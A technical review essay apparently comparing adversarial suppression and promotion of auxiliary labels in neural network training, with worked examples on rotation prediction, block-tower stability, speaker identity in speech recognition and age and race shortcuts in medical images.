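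The most useful missing experiment is suppressing class information on the blur task. Class information should matter little for judging blur, so if suppression is selective, applying it at a weight of 9 should barely reduce accuracy. If blur accuracy fell as much as rotation accuracy did, general damage would be the obvious explanation for both drops. Wang and colleagues tested flipping and blur only with class information added, so the comparison between transformations supports their interpretation of the gain but does not explain the drop in rotation accuracy under suppression.

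The results make it likely that training with class labels helps a network learn to predict rotation, and that the benefit is partly specific to rotation. Yu and Xie's held-out result and the null results for flipping and blur support this. The evidence that a network needs class information to predict rotation is much weaker, because it consists of a drop in training accuracy at one large weight, with no measurement of how much class information the suppression removed.

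### Since publication

NeurIPS published the paper in its main track in 2024, and nobody seems to have independently replicated the rotation experiment or published a critique of it since. Later work on the theme has mostly used the link between class and transformation as a starting point for new training methods. Jeon and colleagues found that separate heads learn some of the same features. They measured this with canonical correlation, which finds the weighted combinations of two sets of features that correlate most strongly. The correlation was lower when the heads could share parts.

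This evidence is related, but it does not replicate the experiment. Their network receives the transformation as input and predicts how the features will change, whereas a rotation network has to work out the transformation from the picture. They also did not add or suppress class labels, so their result cannot show whether class information improves the prediction.

The code for the original experiment includes a function call that stops the class gradient from reaching the encoder. Wang and colleagues provide a command for each arm and tell users to delete this call by hand, but they do not say which arms need the deletion. If someone repeating the experiment leaves the call in every arm, the encoder learns only from rotation in all three, and any differences between them are noise. If they delete it for the baseline as well, the baseline's class head trains the encoder, and the baseline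 becomes another joint-training arm. Recording the size of the class gradient at the encoder in each run would catch both mistakes.

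## Separating class from style and other cues

Suppressing class information can also remove correlated style cues, such as the sky behind a ship, that provide evidence about the angle. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of ships and 20% of trucks have a blue background, and that the two classes are equally common. If an encoder discarded everything about the objects themselves, a probe could still identify the class from the background with 80% accuracy. To reduce the probe's accuracy to 50%, the encoder would have to discard the background too.

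Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trained a network to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, while suppressing information about negation words such as "never". They also varied how often negation and contradiction occurred together. A probe's accuracy on negation stopped falling at a floor that rose with this correlation, because features of contradiction are also clues to negation. A score at that floor therefore doesn't show whether the encoder dropped negation entirely or kept some of it.

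What counts as style depends on the task. Bertoin and Rachelson (2021), in *Disentanglement by Cyclic Reconstruction*, define style as all information in the input that is irrelevant to the task. By that definition, the sky is style for a network that recognises objects but not for one that predicts rotation.

### When either of two cues is enough

Suppose each picture is equally likely to be upright or upside down. A network can tell which from the sky, or from the object's pose, but it can use the pose only if it recognises the object. A network trained with the class suppressed can still be right every time by using the sky, and so can one trained on pictures without sky by using the pose, so accuracy falls to 50% only when both cues are removed.

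Even if removing the class leaves the score unchanged, the ordinary network may still have used the class. It may have relied entirely on pose, and the retrained network may have learned to use the sky instead.

The table compares this case with two others, assuming perfect removal. In the middle column, the network needs both the shading and the class, as in the crater illusion. In the last column, the background is uninformative and only the pose reveals the angle.

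| Removed | Sky or pose is enough | Shading and class both needed | Only pose is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Class | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Style | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Real photographs are likely to mix these cases. If the sky is visible in 80% of pictures and the pose is informative in all of them, removing the class lowers accuracy from 100% to 90%, since $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. If the sky has already been removed from every picture, removing the class lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, so the measured effect of the class depends on whether the sky is still available.

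These columns correspond to the redundant, synergistic and unique parts of partial information decomposition. The sky overlaps with the pose cue, not with the class label itself.

*Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with both redundancy and synergy. The target is the result of three fair coin tosses. The first cue contains the first coin, the second coin and an encrypted copy of the third. The second cue contains the second coin and the key to decrypt the third. The first coin is unique to the first cue, the second is redundant because both cues contain it, and the third is synergistic because recovering it requires both cues.

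Removing the cue with the encrypted coin leaves only the second coin readable, a loss of 2 bits. Removing the cue with the key leaves the first two coins readable, a loss of 1 bit. Removing both cues loses all 3 bits. The separate losses add up to the joint loss, as they would if the cues contributed independently, even though one bit is redundant and another is synergistic.

The general rule explains why. If $\Delta$ is the information about the target that a removal costs, then

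$$\Delta_{\text{both}} - \Delta_{\text{class}} - \Delta_{\text{style}} = \text{redundancy} - \text{synergy}.$$

In the coin example, redundancy and synergy are both 1 bit, so they cancel. For the three columns of the table, redundancy minus synergy is 1, −1 and 0 bits. A positive difference shows that there is some redundancy and a negative one shows that there is some synergy, but zero could mean neither or equal amounts of both.

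More data cannot resolve this. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) points out that the framework relates three classical information quantities to four parts, so it needs a further definition to fix the values of the parts. Halder and colleagues take a cue's unique information to be the least information about the target that it adds to the other cue, across all joint distributions that preserve the true relation between the target and each cue separately.

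### Removing class, style, both or neither

The four rows of the table also describe an experiment in which researchers would train one network normally, one with class information removed, one with style removed and one with both removed. Wang and colleagues' suppression experiment covers only the first two conditions, so it cannot show how much of the remaining rotation accuracy came from style.

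The arm with both cues removed needs its own control. Two adversarial losses probably do more general damage to an encoder than one, and that could be mistaken for redundancy between the cues. Suppressing the class together with a random tint would give a fairer comparison. The researchers should compare losses as well as accuracies, because a ceiling on accuracy can hide the benefit of a second cue.

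*Reducing Domain Gap by Reducing Style Bias* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes style by the mean and standard deviation of each channel in a network's early layers, where a channel is a map of how strongly one feature is present across the image. It treats the spatial arrangement of the features as content. During training, the method mixes each image's channel statistics with those of another image, so that the classifier learns to rely on arrangement. A second classifier receives the original statistics with another image's arrangement, so that it learns to rely on style, and the early layers learn to make this second classifier fail.

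They tested the method on 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A larger adversarial weight made the network identify the shape more often and the texture less often. It did not always improve overall accuracy, because it also made training harder.

For rotation, this method would miss the most obvious style cue, the position of the sky. Turning a picture does not change its average colour, so replacing the colour statistics would leave that position visible. Nam and colleagues define the position as content. Some channels inside a network, such as those that detect vertical edges, do have different averages after a turn, so the method might remove part of the evidence of rotation.

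A more direct approach would be to cut out the objects and paste them onto backgrounds rotated by a separate random angle. The network would then have to predict the object's angle without any information from the background. Quarter turns fit a square frame exactly, so the frame would not reveal the background's angle. This would remove the background cue without an adversary, though lighting on the object could still reveal its angle.

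### An adversarial filter for shortcuts

Minderer and colleagues made the training images harder instead of suppressing a label. Between each image and the encoder, they placed a small network called a lens, which alters the image. The encoder learns to predict the rotation, and the lens learns to make it fail while changing the picture as little as possible. In the simplest version, the lens minimises

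$$L_{\text{lens}} = -L_{\text{rot}} + \lambda \lVert x - \text{lens}(x) \rVert^2,$$

where the last term measures how much the pixels have changed. A large $\lambda$ allows only small changes. Minderer and colleagues reasoned that the features easiest for the encoder to exploit would also be the easiest for the lens to attack.

They first tested the lens on the artificial shortcuts they had added to CIFAR-10. They measured object accuracy with a linear classifier trained on the features. With an arrow in each image, the lens raised accuracy from 17.8% to 76.8%. With shifted colour channels, it raised accuracy from 19.3% to 73.5%. Both results are close to the 81.8% for clean images.

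These results are a real example of redundancy, since the encoder learned about objects again once the lens had hidden the arrow. Suppressing the class in the images with arrows would probably hardly change rotation accuracy, although object features clearly help with the same task when the arrow is hidden.

On ordinary photographs, the gains were much smaller. For rotation training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the lens raised object recognition accuracy from 46.6% to 48.6%. Using the same features to recognise scenes in another collection, Places205, raised accuracy from 39.2% to 40.6%. Both results used features from the altered and original images together. With altered images alone, the gains were about 1.1 and 0.5 percentage points.

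Part of the gain may have little to do with shortcuts, because adversarial changes to training images may help even when they do not remove a recognisable cue. Minderer and colleagues also tried a standard attack that shifts each pixel slightly to raise the rotation loss. It reached 48.1% on ImageNet, a gain about three-quarters as large as the lens's.

The lens hid the heads and feet of animals as well as watermarks and text. In one series of pictures, it altered an animal's eyes and nose even at the largest $\lambda$, but altered the legs only at smaller values. The ImageNet photographs it changed most, compared with a lens trained on video frames, all showed dogs, which are over-represented in ImageNet. The lens would therefore be a poor way to remove style in a class-by-style design, because it would remove some class information too.

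Minderer and colleagues define shortcuts by how easily they solve the training task, since any cue might be useful for some later task. For example, in their trial with SimCLR, the contrastive method, the lens reduced colour saturation and blurred fine detail. It did not improve object recognition on ImageNet with a linear classifier, but it raised the average score on 19 varied visual tasks from 48.79 to 51.51. Scores on natural photographs fell slightly, while those on tasks about the structure of a scene rose from 33.82 to 40.17.

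### Stronger distortion of the training images

Wang and colleagues propose distorting the training images more as a simpler way to remove style shortcuts. They compared undistorted images, images with random crops and mirroring, and images with the heavier distortions used for SimCLR, which include colour changes.

The table shows results for an ordinary ResNet-18 and a rotation-equivariant version, whose architecture handles quarter turns exactly. The percentage before each slash is rotation accuracy on the training images, and the percentage after it is a linear probe's object accuracy on test images.

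| Images | Network | Undistorted | Crops and mirroring | SimCLR distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 99.98 / 56.92 | 97.71 / 57.32 | 83.26 / 59.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation-equivariant | 100.00 / 72.32 | 99.97 / 82.54 | 91.98 / 82.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 99.83 / 11.31 | 90.94 / 13.19 | 68.29 / 10.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | Rotation-equivariant | 100.00 / 32.38 | 99.88 / 49.47 | 82.69 / 37.11 |

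Wang and colleagues cite the result in the first row as evidence for their advice to prune shortcuts. The result fits the idea that distortion damages style cues and so pushes the encoder towards class cues.

The other rows support the advice less strongly. On CIFAR-100, the SimCLR distortions lowered the ordinary network's object accuracy from 11.31% to 10.65%. Compared with crops and mirroring alone, they improved object accuracy only in the first row, and in the last row they lowered it by more than 12 percentage points.

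Wang and colleagues overstate the effect of the distortions. They write that the distortions bring RotNet (82.26%) close to SimCLR (89.49%), but the 82.26% comes from the rotation-equivariant network, which did marginally better without the distortions. The ordinary network reached 59.06% with them.

Results on CIFAR-100 probably fell because the distortions also damage class information. Colour is mostly style when telling horses from trucks, but it helps distinguish apples from oranges, which are both CIFAR-100 classes. The drop in rotation accuracy doesn't measure only reliance on style either, because distortion also makes memorising harder.

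Combining distortion with class suppression would be more informative. If style and class are partly redundant, suppressing the class should reduce rotation accuracy more on heavily distorted images than on clean ones. Wang and colleagues ran their suppression experiment only with crops and mirroring, so they did not test this.

### Varying how much content two styles share

Researchers can sometimes control a cue exactly by choosing the data. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) did this in *Style or Content?*, where style is the target and content is the possible shortcut. They trained a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa to identify which English translation of the Bible a passage came from. The classifier is meant to learn how each translation is written, but if the training data contain different passages from each translation, it can instead learn which passages go with which translation.

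Liu and colleagues measure the overlap in content by

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{I(P;T)}{H(T)},$$

where $P$ is the passage and $T$ the translation. At $\alpha = 0$, no passage appears in more than one translation, so the passage determines the answer. At $\alpha = 1$, every passage appears in all of them and gives no clue. Suppose there are two translations with 100 passages each, and $\alpha = 0.4$. The translations then share 40 passages and have 60 each to themselves. Someone who had memorised the lists but knew nothing about style would be right on all 120 exclusive texts and half of the 80 shared ones, an accuracy of 80%.

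With two translations, a classifier trained with no overlap ($\alpha = 0$) reached 94.9% accuracy on test data that also had no overlap, but only 55.3% on data with full overlap, barely better than guessing. A classifier trained with full overlap scored between about 86% and 89% at every level of overlap in the test data. Training with partial overlap also helped, raising accuracy on fully overlapping test data to 65.4% at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 81.8% at $\alpha = 0.6$.

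All the training sets contained the same number of texts, so those with full overlap had only half as many different passages. The classifiers trained on them still recognised style better.

This experiment separates whether a classifier relies on content from whether it needs content to learn the task, which a single accuracy could not do. The classifier trained without overlap relied heavily on content, since it failed when content stopped being informative. But content was not necessary for learning the task, because a classifier trained without that cue still reached 86.7% accuracy. If Liu and colleagues had only removed style from the non-overlapping data, accuracy would probably have stayed high, and they might have wrongly concluded that style was uninformative.

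They also tested whether a probe could use the classifiers' representations to match each passage to the same passage in another translation. It succeeded more than 70% of the time for classifiers trained without overlap and less than 10% for those trained with full overlap. RoBERTa's features identified the passages well at the start of training, and this information faded gradually, without an adversary, when it did not help with the task.

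That contrasts with Ravichander and colleagues' finding that networks can retain useless information about tense. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues probed a layer inside the classification head, where information that does not affect the answer may be more likely to disappear.

### Suppressing the topic of a text

Researchers who cannot control the content of texts can try to suppress it. In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) trained a network to identify a writer's native language from English text. With ten equally common native languages, its accuracy was 52.5% on posts from Reddit forums about Europe and 25.7% on posts from other forums. Much of the difference came from place names. When the researchers masked the 20 words most typical of each native language, such as "Sweden" for Swedish speakers, accuracy on the European forums fell to 32.8%.

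They then trained an adversary to predict the topic and trained the encoder to make the adversary's predictions uniform. After each round the adversary appeared to fail, but with further training it could recover the topic accurately, because the encoder had only changed how it represented the topic. They therefore trained a new adversary in every round, kept the old ones, and trained the encoder against one picked at random from the growing collection.

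In *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, Wegge and Klinger (2023) used gradient reversal to suppress topic information in networks that predict emotions. They trained each network on all topics except one, then tested it on both the training topics and the held-out one. They also predicted appraisals, which are a person's judgments about an event, such as whether it was within their control.

The table gives accuracy for native language and F1 scores for emotions and appraisals, before and after topic suppression. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the network finds.

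| Target task | Texts | Familiar topics or forums | New topics or forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | Student essays | 62.0 → 61.9 | 58.3 → 60.4 |
| Native language | Reddit posts | 52.5 → 48.8 | 25.7 → 22.9 |
| Emotion | Descriptions of personal events | 68 → 71 | 59 → 65 |
| Emotion | Tweets, mostly political | 47 → 25 | 46 → 23 |
| Emotion | Children's stories | 85 → 83 | 84 → 82 |
| Appraisal | Average of three collections | 69 → 52 | 66 → 51 |

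Suppressing topic improved performance on new topics for the student essays and the descriptions of personal events. On Reddit, it lowered performance on new forums, which suggests that topic is not only a misleading shortcut there, although Kumar, Wintner and colleagues describe their model as generalising better. Masking the typical words had also lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on those forums, from 25.7% to 21.0%. Place names are evidently still useful there, since people mention their home countries in all kinds of discussions.

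Their definition of topic makes some loss hard to avoid. They scored each text by how strongly its words were associated with each of the ten native languages, so the "topic" was itself a rough guess at the target. An encoder that completely hides this guess must also hide whatever the guess reveals about the native language.

Topic suppression reduced the network's dependence on place names. Masking the 20 typical words lowered accuracy on the European forums by 10.1 percentage points with suppression and 19.7 without it. An analysis of which words most affected the predictions still found several country names.

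For the tweets, Wegge and Klinger suggest that the classifier had relied so heavily on topic that little other evidence remained. It seems at least as likely that suppression damaged the classifier more generally. Before suppression, it did almost as well on the topic missing from its training data as on familiar ones, so it can't have depended much on having seen the topic before. Gradient reversal also worked very badly for Kumar, Wintner and colleagues, giving 12.7% accuracy on the essays, where guessing gives about 9%. Their own method of suppressing the same topics gave 61.9%.

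### When balancing the data is cleaner

Balancing the data changes which cues are informative. It works best when a cue and the target are correlated in the training data and researchers can find or make enough examples that break the correlation. It needs no adversary or weight $\lambda$, and the encoder can keep any feature that still helps.

Waterbirds is a standard test of this because most of its waterbirds appear on water and most of its landbirds on land, so a classifier can learn the background instead of the bird. Halder and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It rose from 29.75% to 86.60% when they trained on equal numbers of each combination, and to 92.99% when they gave every bird a background that was half land and half water.

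They also estimated how much unique information the background gave about the type of bird. Balancing lowered the estimate from 0.167 to 0.0001 bit. A decrease is the expected result, but the numbers are unreliable. For the balanced images, the four parts of the decomposition add up to only 0.035 bit, but a classifier that is right at least 86.6% of the time on two equally common types needs at least 0.43 bit. Their method first sorts birds and backgrounds into a small number of clusters, which probably discards most of the useful detail.

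Adversarial suppression is particularly unreliable when the suppressed label is correlated with the one being predicted. Kumar, Tan and Sharma consider a network that predicts a person's profession while hiding gender. They describe two encoders that both allow perfect prediction of profession and leave the adversary at 50% accuracy on gender. One uses only features of the profession, while the other mixes in some gender information, which separates the professions by a wider margin, so training can favour it. In one of their experiments, adversarial training made a classifier rely more on the suppressed concept, which it had used little before.

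They recommend this kind of test for any removal method. Researchers first train a "clean" classifier on data in which the unwanted label has only one value, so the label cannot help predict the target, and then apply the removal method to that classifier. If the classifier gets worse or starts to use the label, the removal method is at fault.

Balancing equalises only the attributes that researchers have recorded. Liu and colleagues, for example, balanced exact passages but treated two different passages on the same subject as unrelated. Balancing may also discard many examples when one combination of attributes is rare, which is a particular concern in rebalanced medical datasets.

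Balancing object classes across rotation angles is unnecessary because every class already appears equally often at every angle. Training on a single class also has a different effect here than in Kumar, Tan and Sharma's test. If every picture shows a horse, the training effectively gives the network the class instead of removing class information.

Researchers could test this without an adversary by training a separate rotation network for each class and comparing the average loss on new images with that of networks trained on mixed classes. Each network would need the same number of training images. If knowing the class helps, the single-class networks should do better. But their training images would also be less varied, which could itself lower the loss, so the researchers should repeat the comparison with groups of images chosen by background colour or another style feature.

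## Varying the strength in both directions

An experiment with three arms tests only one level of joint training and one of suppression. A single level could mislead, since Song and Shmatikov's gender network collapsed between two nearby suppression weights. A graded design trains networks at many weights, which makes such sudden changes visible.

### From suppression to promotion

A graded design trains networks on the same combined loss as the three arms, varying only the label's weight $w$ from negative (suppression) through zero (observation only) to positive (promotion). In *Neural Stethoscopes*, Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2018) presented negative, zero and positive weights as the adversarial, analytic and auxiliary settings of one tool. They published the work in 2019 as *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes*.

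The weight is a poor measure of how much label information the encoder contains, since stronger suppression sometimes removes less, as it did in Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment network. A better method is to freeze each encoder, train a fresh probe on it, and plot target-task performance against the probe's score, which also serves as the manipulation check.

The axis for label information needs two reference points: the score of a network trained from the start to predict the label, and the score from guessing without looking at the input. If all the networks score close together within this range, the experiment has hardly varied the label information, so a flat line is weak evidence that this information doesn't help the other task.

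A correlation can miss an effect that rises and then falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five networks with steadily increasing label information score 70, 80, 90, 80 and 70 on the target task. The correlation between label information and score is zero, even though the amount of label information affects the score.

A plot against probe scores has its own weakness, because researchers choose the weight but not the probe score. Two networks trained with the same weight from different random starts will differ a little in both the probe score and the score on the other task, and some starts may improve both. Averaging over the runs at each weight reduces this problem.

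One could then divide the change in target accuracy by the change in probe accuracy. Suppose that moving $w$ from 0 to −1 lowers probe accuracy from 80% to 70% and target accuracy from 90% to 88%. Target accuracy then falls by 0.2 points for each point of probe accuracy lost. But this assumes that the weight affects the target only through label information. If suppressing an irrelevant label equally strongly lowers target accuracy by 1.5 points, only the remaining 0.5 points can be attributed to label information, and the ratio falls to 0.05.

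### Block towers and a misleading cue

Fuchs and colleagues trained networks to predict from a picture whether a tower of blocks would stand. A tower stands if, at every joint, the block below supports the centre of mass of everything above it. They call this global stability. Local stability depends only on the block immediately above each joint, as if nothing rested on that block. The two are easy to confuse but can differ, because the weight above a badly placed block can hold it in position, and a tower can lean far enough to fall even if each block is well placed on the one below.

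They simulated 4,000 towers, 1,000 for each combination of the two properties, and rendered each from 16 camera angles. The two properties agree in "easy" towers and disagree in "hard" ones. The table shows how accurately an Inception-v4 image network predicted global stability after training on different towers.

| Training towers | Easy: stands, locally stable | Easy: falls, locally unstable | Hard: stands, locally unstable | Hard: falls, locally stable |
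|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| Easy only | 98% | 97% | 68% | 65% |
| Hard only | 35% | 66% | 34% | 67% |

A network trained only on easy towers can learn either local or global stability, because both always give the right answer. On hard towers they always give opposite answers. A network that learned only local stability would get every hard tower wrong, and one that learned only global stability would get nearly all of them right. The network's accuracy on hard towers was about 66%, so its predictions matched global stability about twice as often as local stability.

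Fuchs and colleagues also count the network's failure after training on hard towers as a sign that local stability influences it, but this is less convincing. On hard towers, local stability still predicts the answer, only in reverse, so a network that used it would have done very well on them and very badly on easy ones. Instead, the network classified about two-thirds of the towers in every category as unstable, so it seems to have learned almost nothing.

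For the graded experiment, they trained the target head on easy towers only and the second head on the local stability of all towers. As they suppressed local stability information more strongly, accuracy on hard towers rose from 66% to as much as 88%, while accuracy on easy towers stayed high. When they promoted this information instead, accuracy rose slightly on easy towers and fell on hard ones.

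The second head's training data included pictures of hard towers, which the encoder would not otherwise have received. This extra variety could have improved the features even without suppression. Fuchs and colleagues point out that the promoted networks were trained on the same extra pictures and did worse. An advantage of testing both directions is that each can serve as a control for the other. The control is imperfect here because promoting a misleading cue could have hidden a benefit from the extra pictures. Suppressing something irrelevant, such as the colour of the top block, would test more directly whether the extra pictures helped.

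They also measured the correlation between a network's predictions and true local stability. In a balanced test set, if a network predicts "stands" about half the time, this correlation is roughly its accuracy on easy towers minus its accuracy on hard ones. For the network trained on easy towers, that gives $0.975 - 0.665 = 0.31$. The correlation helps describe the bias but adds little evidence beyond the two accuracies.

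At a weight of around −10, performance on the target task began to break down, and the correlation with local stability rose again. This happened because the encoder was trained with flipped labels, which reward it for making the second head wrong rather than merely unsure. To push the head's accuracy below 50%, the encoder has to detect each tower's local stability, so very strong suppression can bring back the feature it is meant to discourage.

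Adding a label helped when Fuchs and colleagues used a good one. They trained the second head to predict the joint at which a tower in the hard set fails, and overall accuracy rose from 51% to 90%. The gains were clear at weights between 0.5 and 16, but accuracy returned to chance at much larger weights. The failing joint is a more detailed version of the target, since a tower with a failing joint falls. This gain therefore resembles the one from antivirus vendors' verdicts in *ALOHA*, and it does not test whether a label independent of the target can help.

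Fuchs and colleagues also tried the design on handwritten digits, adding artificial hints about the right answer that were informative during training but useless at test time. When bright pixels in the image carried the hint, promotion lowered test accuracy and moderate suppression raised it, but strong suppression soon began to remove information about the digit too. In another version, a separate encoder processed the hint, and the second head received only that encoder's output. Suppression then hid the hint without changing the image features. This separation is rarely possible with images, because one encoder has to process everything in them.

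### A benefit without removal

To test whether suppression removed information about local stability, as the improvement on hard towers suggests, Fuchs and colleagues trained a network adversarially for 120 epochs, froze it, and continued to train the second head. The head's accuracy on local stability recovered to the level it reached on an ordinary network, which suggests that the frozen network still contained the information.

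They conclude that the encoder retained the information but kept changing how it represented the information, which made it less accessible. The second head could not adapt fast enough while the encoder was changing. On their account, the target head had the same difficulty and so came to depend less on local stability.

Another difference was that the target head was a single linear layer, while the second head had a hidden layer. If training had made the encoder's representation of local stability nonlinear, only the second head could recover it. A linear probe on the frozen encoder would help distinguish this from the moving-target explanation.

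In a plot of task performance against probe accuracy, this suppressed network and the baseline would sit at the same horizontal position but at different heights. The gain is therefore good evidence that adversarial training changed what the network relied on, but it doesn't show how well the network would do without the information. For the same reason, class suppression could lower rotation accuracy while leaving the class perfectly readable.

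Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, found similar cases. They built training sets in which a confounder matched the target label in 95% of images, then tested on images where the match was reversed. They also classified each image's confounder from its 30 nearest neighbours in the representation to see what confounder information remained.

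On chest X-rays, where the target was fluid around the lungs and the confounder was sex, the ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.46 on the reversed images. Showing the network rare combinations more often raised this to 0.84, although sex could still be read with 67% accuracy, down from 85%. On handwritten digits, where the confounder was stroke thickness, the same rebalancing raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.97, while the accuracy of reading thickness rose from 80% to 84%. On eye scans, where the confounder was an artificial image filter, adversarial training raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.93, and the filter could still be read with 76% accuracy.

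Removing information about the confounder still seems worthwhile in this setting. One of the most reliable methods combined rebalancing with a penalty on dependence between the features for the target and those for the confounder. It brought prediction of the confounder close to chance, at 52% to 55%, and gave AUROCs of 0.98, 0.85 and 0.98 on the three reversed test sets.

### Speaker identity in speech recognition

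Researchers have tried to improve speech recognition both by adding information about the speaker and by removing it. *Overview of Speaker Modeling and Its Applications* (2024) describes systems that receive a representation of the speaker as an extra input, to adapt to that person's voice, and systems trained adversarially to ignore who is speaking. Other researchers have trained a single network to recognise both the speaker and the speech. Earlier studies reported gains both from this joint training and from suppressing speaker information.

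Adi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2018) compared joint training with suppression in *To Reverse the Gradient or Not*, using the same architecture and data for both. Their network had 17 convolutional layers and learned to transcribe 81.5 hours of newspaper text read aloud by 283 speakers. They attached a speaker classifier after layer 2, 8 or 15. They gave the classifier's loss a weight of 0.5 for joint training. For suppression, they raised the weight gradually from 0 to 0.2, because reversing the gradient from the start could make training diverge.

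The table gives error rates, with ranges over the three positions of the classifier. Lower is better.

| Training | Letter errors, development set | Word errors, development set | Letter errors, test set | Word errors, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech only | 7.2% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 5.9% |
| Speaker identity added | 7.2–7.3% | 9.8–10.1% | 4.8–4.9% | 5.7–5.9% |
| Speaker identity suppressed | 7.2–7.3% | 9.8–10.0% | 4.7–4.8% | 5.6–5.8% |

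In both directions, word errors were the same or slightly lower on the test set and slightly higher on the development set. Adi and colleagues suggest that both losses act as regularisation, since each further constrains the network's weights. This could explain the small gains on the test set, but so could noise, especially as errors rose on the development set. They report a single figure for each setting, without error bars.

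They also trained new speaker classifiers on the frozen networks. In all three arms, the speaker was harder to identify from later layers than from earlier ones. Speech training alone evidently makes the network discard much of the speaker information before it produces the transcription. This leaves less for suppression to remove, and a network that learns more about the speaker in layer 2 can still discard that information over the next 15 layers.

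Neither method changed this recogniser's error rates by more than 0.4 percentage points at these weights, so someone building it would have gained little from either. Speaker information could still be relevant to recognising speech. The weights may have been too small to change that information much, the network may have had other ways to get the same benefit, or benefits and harms may have cancelled out. For example, speaker information could help the network interpret an unusual vowel but make it less accurate on voices that were not in its training data.

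A null result is more useful when researchers state how large an effect they can rule out. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) does this for another question, whether patients whose age, race or sex is more strongly encoded in a chest X-ray model are also more vulnerable to privacy leaks. On one dataset, all 72 associations were equivalent to zero by its criteria. The partial correlations were at most 0.035 in size, with 95% intervals no wider than 0.056 either way. On a second dataset, only 22 of 28 associations met the equivalence criterion for correlation. For the others, the paper claims only that stronger encoding did not increase leakage. This was an observational comparison between patients, but stating the same kind of limit would make a flat result in a graded experiment much easier to interpret.

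Adi and colleagues then added about 35 hours of speech from 132 other speakers, using only its speaker labels, and trained adversarially on the combined data. Letter errors fell to 6.8–6.9% on the development set and 4.6–4.7% on the test set. Word errors did not improve, and on the test set they rose to 6.0–6.3%. Because they used the extra speech only for suppression, we can't tell whether suppression or the additional audio lowered the letter errors. A joint-training run on the same recordings would have provided a control like the one in the block-tower experiment.

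Adding and removing class information both seem to help with skin images. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell malignant from benign lesions. Some networks learned only this task, some also learned to predict the patient's sex or age, and some were trained to suppress that attribute. The researchers varied the proportion of men and women in the training sets and tested on balanced ones. Both joint training and suppression narrowed or closed the performance gap between the sexes when the training data were balanced or mostly female, but neither helped much when the data were mostly male.

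Since the two methods push sex information in opposite directions, the natural explanation is a shared side effect, such as regularisation. Alternatively, the relation between sex information and performance could be U-shaped, with the ordinary network near the bottom. Training new probes on all three networks would show whether the two methods changed the amount of sex information. Raumanns and colleagues use the accuracy of the jointly trained head to confirm that their network learned the attribute, but this does not show whether the suppressed network lost it.

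### Age and fairness in medical images

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) turned the graded design into a statistical test called ShorT. The target task was to detect a condition such as effusion (fluid around the lungs) in a chest X-ray, and the label they intervened on was the patient's age. They mainly measured fairness, defined as whether the network's error rates varied with age.

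They trained 125 networks, using 25 different weights on the age loss and five random seeds for each weight. They then froze every encoder and trained a new linear layer to predict age. A network trained directly on age had an average error of 6.4 years, while always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years. The ordinary effusion network's error was 11.9 years, less than a quarter of the way from guessing to training directly on age. Varying the weight produced networks with errors across most of the range between 6.4 and 13.6 years.

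They measured unfairness by fitting two logistic regressions on age, one for the rate of correct detections among patients with the condition and one for the rate of false alarms among patients without it. The average size of the two slopes per year of age, $s$, is zero when neither rate changes steadily with age. Performance differs by a factor of about $e^{s\,\Delta a}$ between patients $\Delta a$ years apart in age, so $s = 0.02$ means a difference of roughly 22% per decade.

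If the networks use age as a shortcut, those that predict age poorly should be fairer. Brown and colleagues tested this with Spearman's correlation, which compares how the networks rank on age error and on unfairness. A larger age error means less age information, so a negative correlation indicates a shortcut.

They ran the test on the original X-rays and on two altered training sets. For the biased set, they dropped some older patients without effusion and some younger patients with it. For the balanced set, they roughly matched the ages of patients with and without effusion. The table also includes a network they tested on acne, which identifies skin conditions from photographs.

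| Condition and training data | Difference in mean age, with and without the condition | Correlation of age error with unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, balanced | About 0 years | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | Below 0.001 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The three effusion results follow the order expected if age were a shortcut. In the biased data, suppressing age roughly halved the unfairness and slightly reduced overall accuracy. In the original data, suppressing age made the networks slightly fairer but less accurate, while promoting it had no noticeable effect on accuracy.

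Comparing the data sets also shows why a probe alone cannot detect a shortcut. Among networks with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average $s$ was 0.0016 for those trained on balanced data and 0.0384 for those trained on biased data. Performance therefore differed by 1.6% per decade of age in the first group and 47% in the second, although the networks in both groups had about the same amount of readable age information.

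Müller and Berens likewise found that the benefit of their methods depended on how strongly the confounder was correlated with the target in the training data. They saw no substantial gain on digits until the two matched in more than 85% of images, and gains on eye scans appeared at around 90%. A suppression experiment on data with a weak correlation might therefore find no effect, even when the same network would readily use the cue in other data.

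The test gave a clear positive result for race. Brown and colleagues trained networks to detect an enlarged heart and varied how well a probe could tell Black from White patients. They scored the probe by AUROC, so here a higher score means more race information, and a shortcut gives a positive correlation. The correlation was 0.469 (p < 0.001). Some of the networks were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate.

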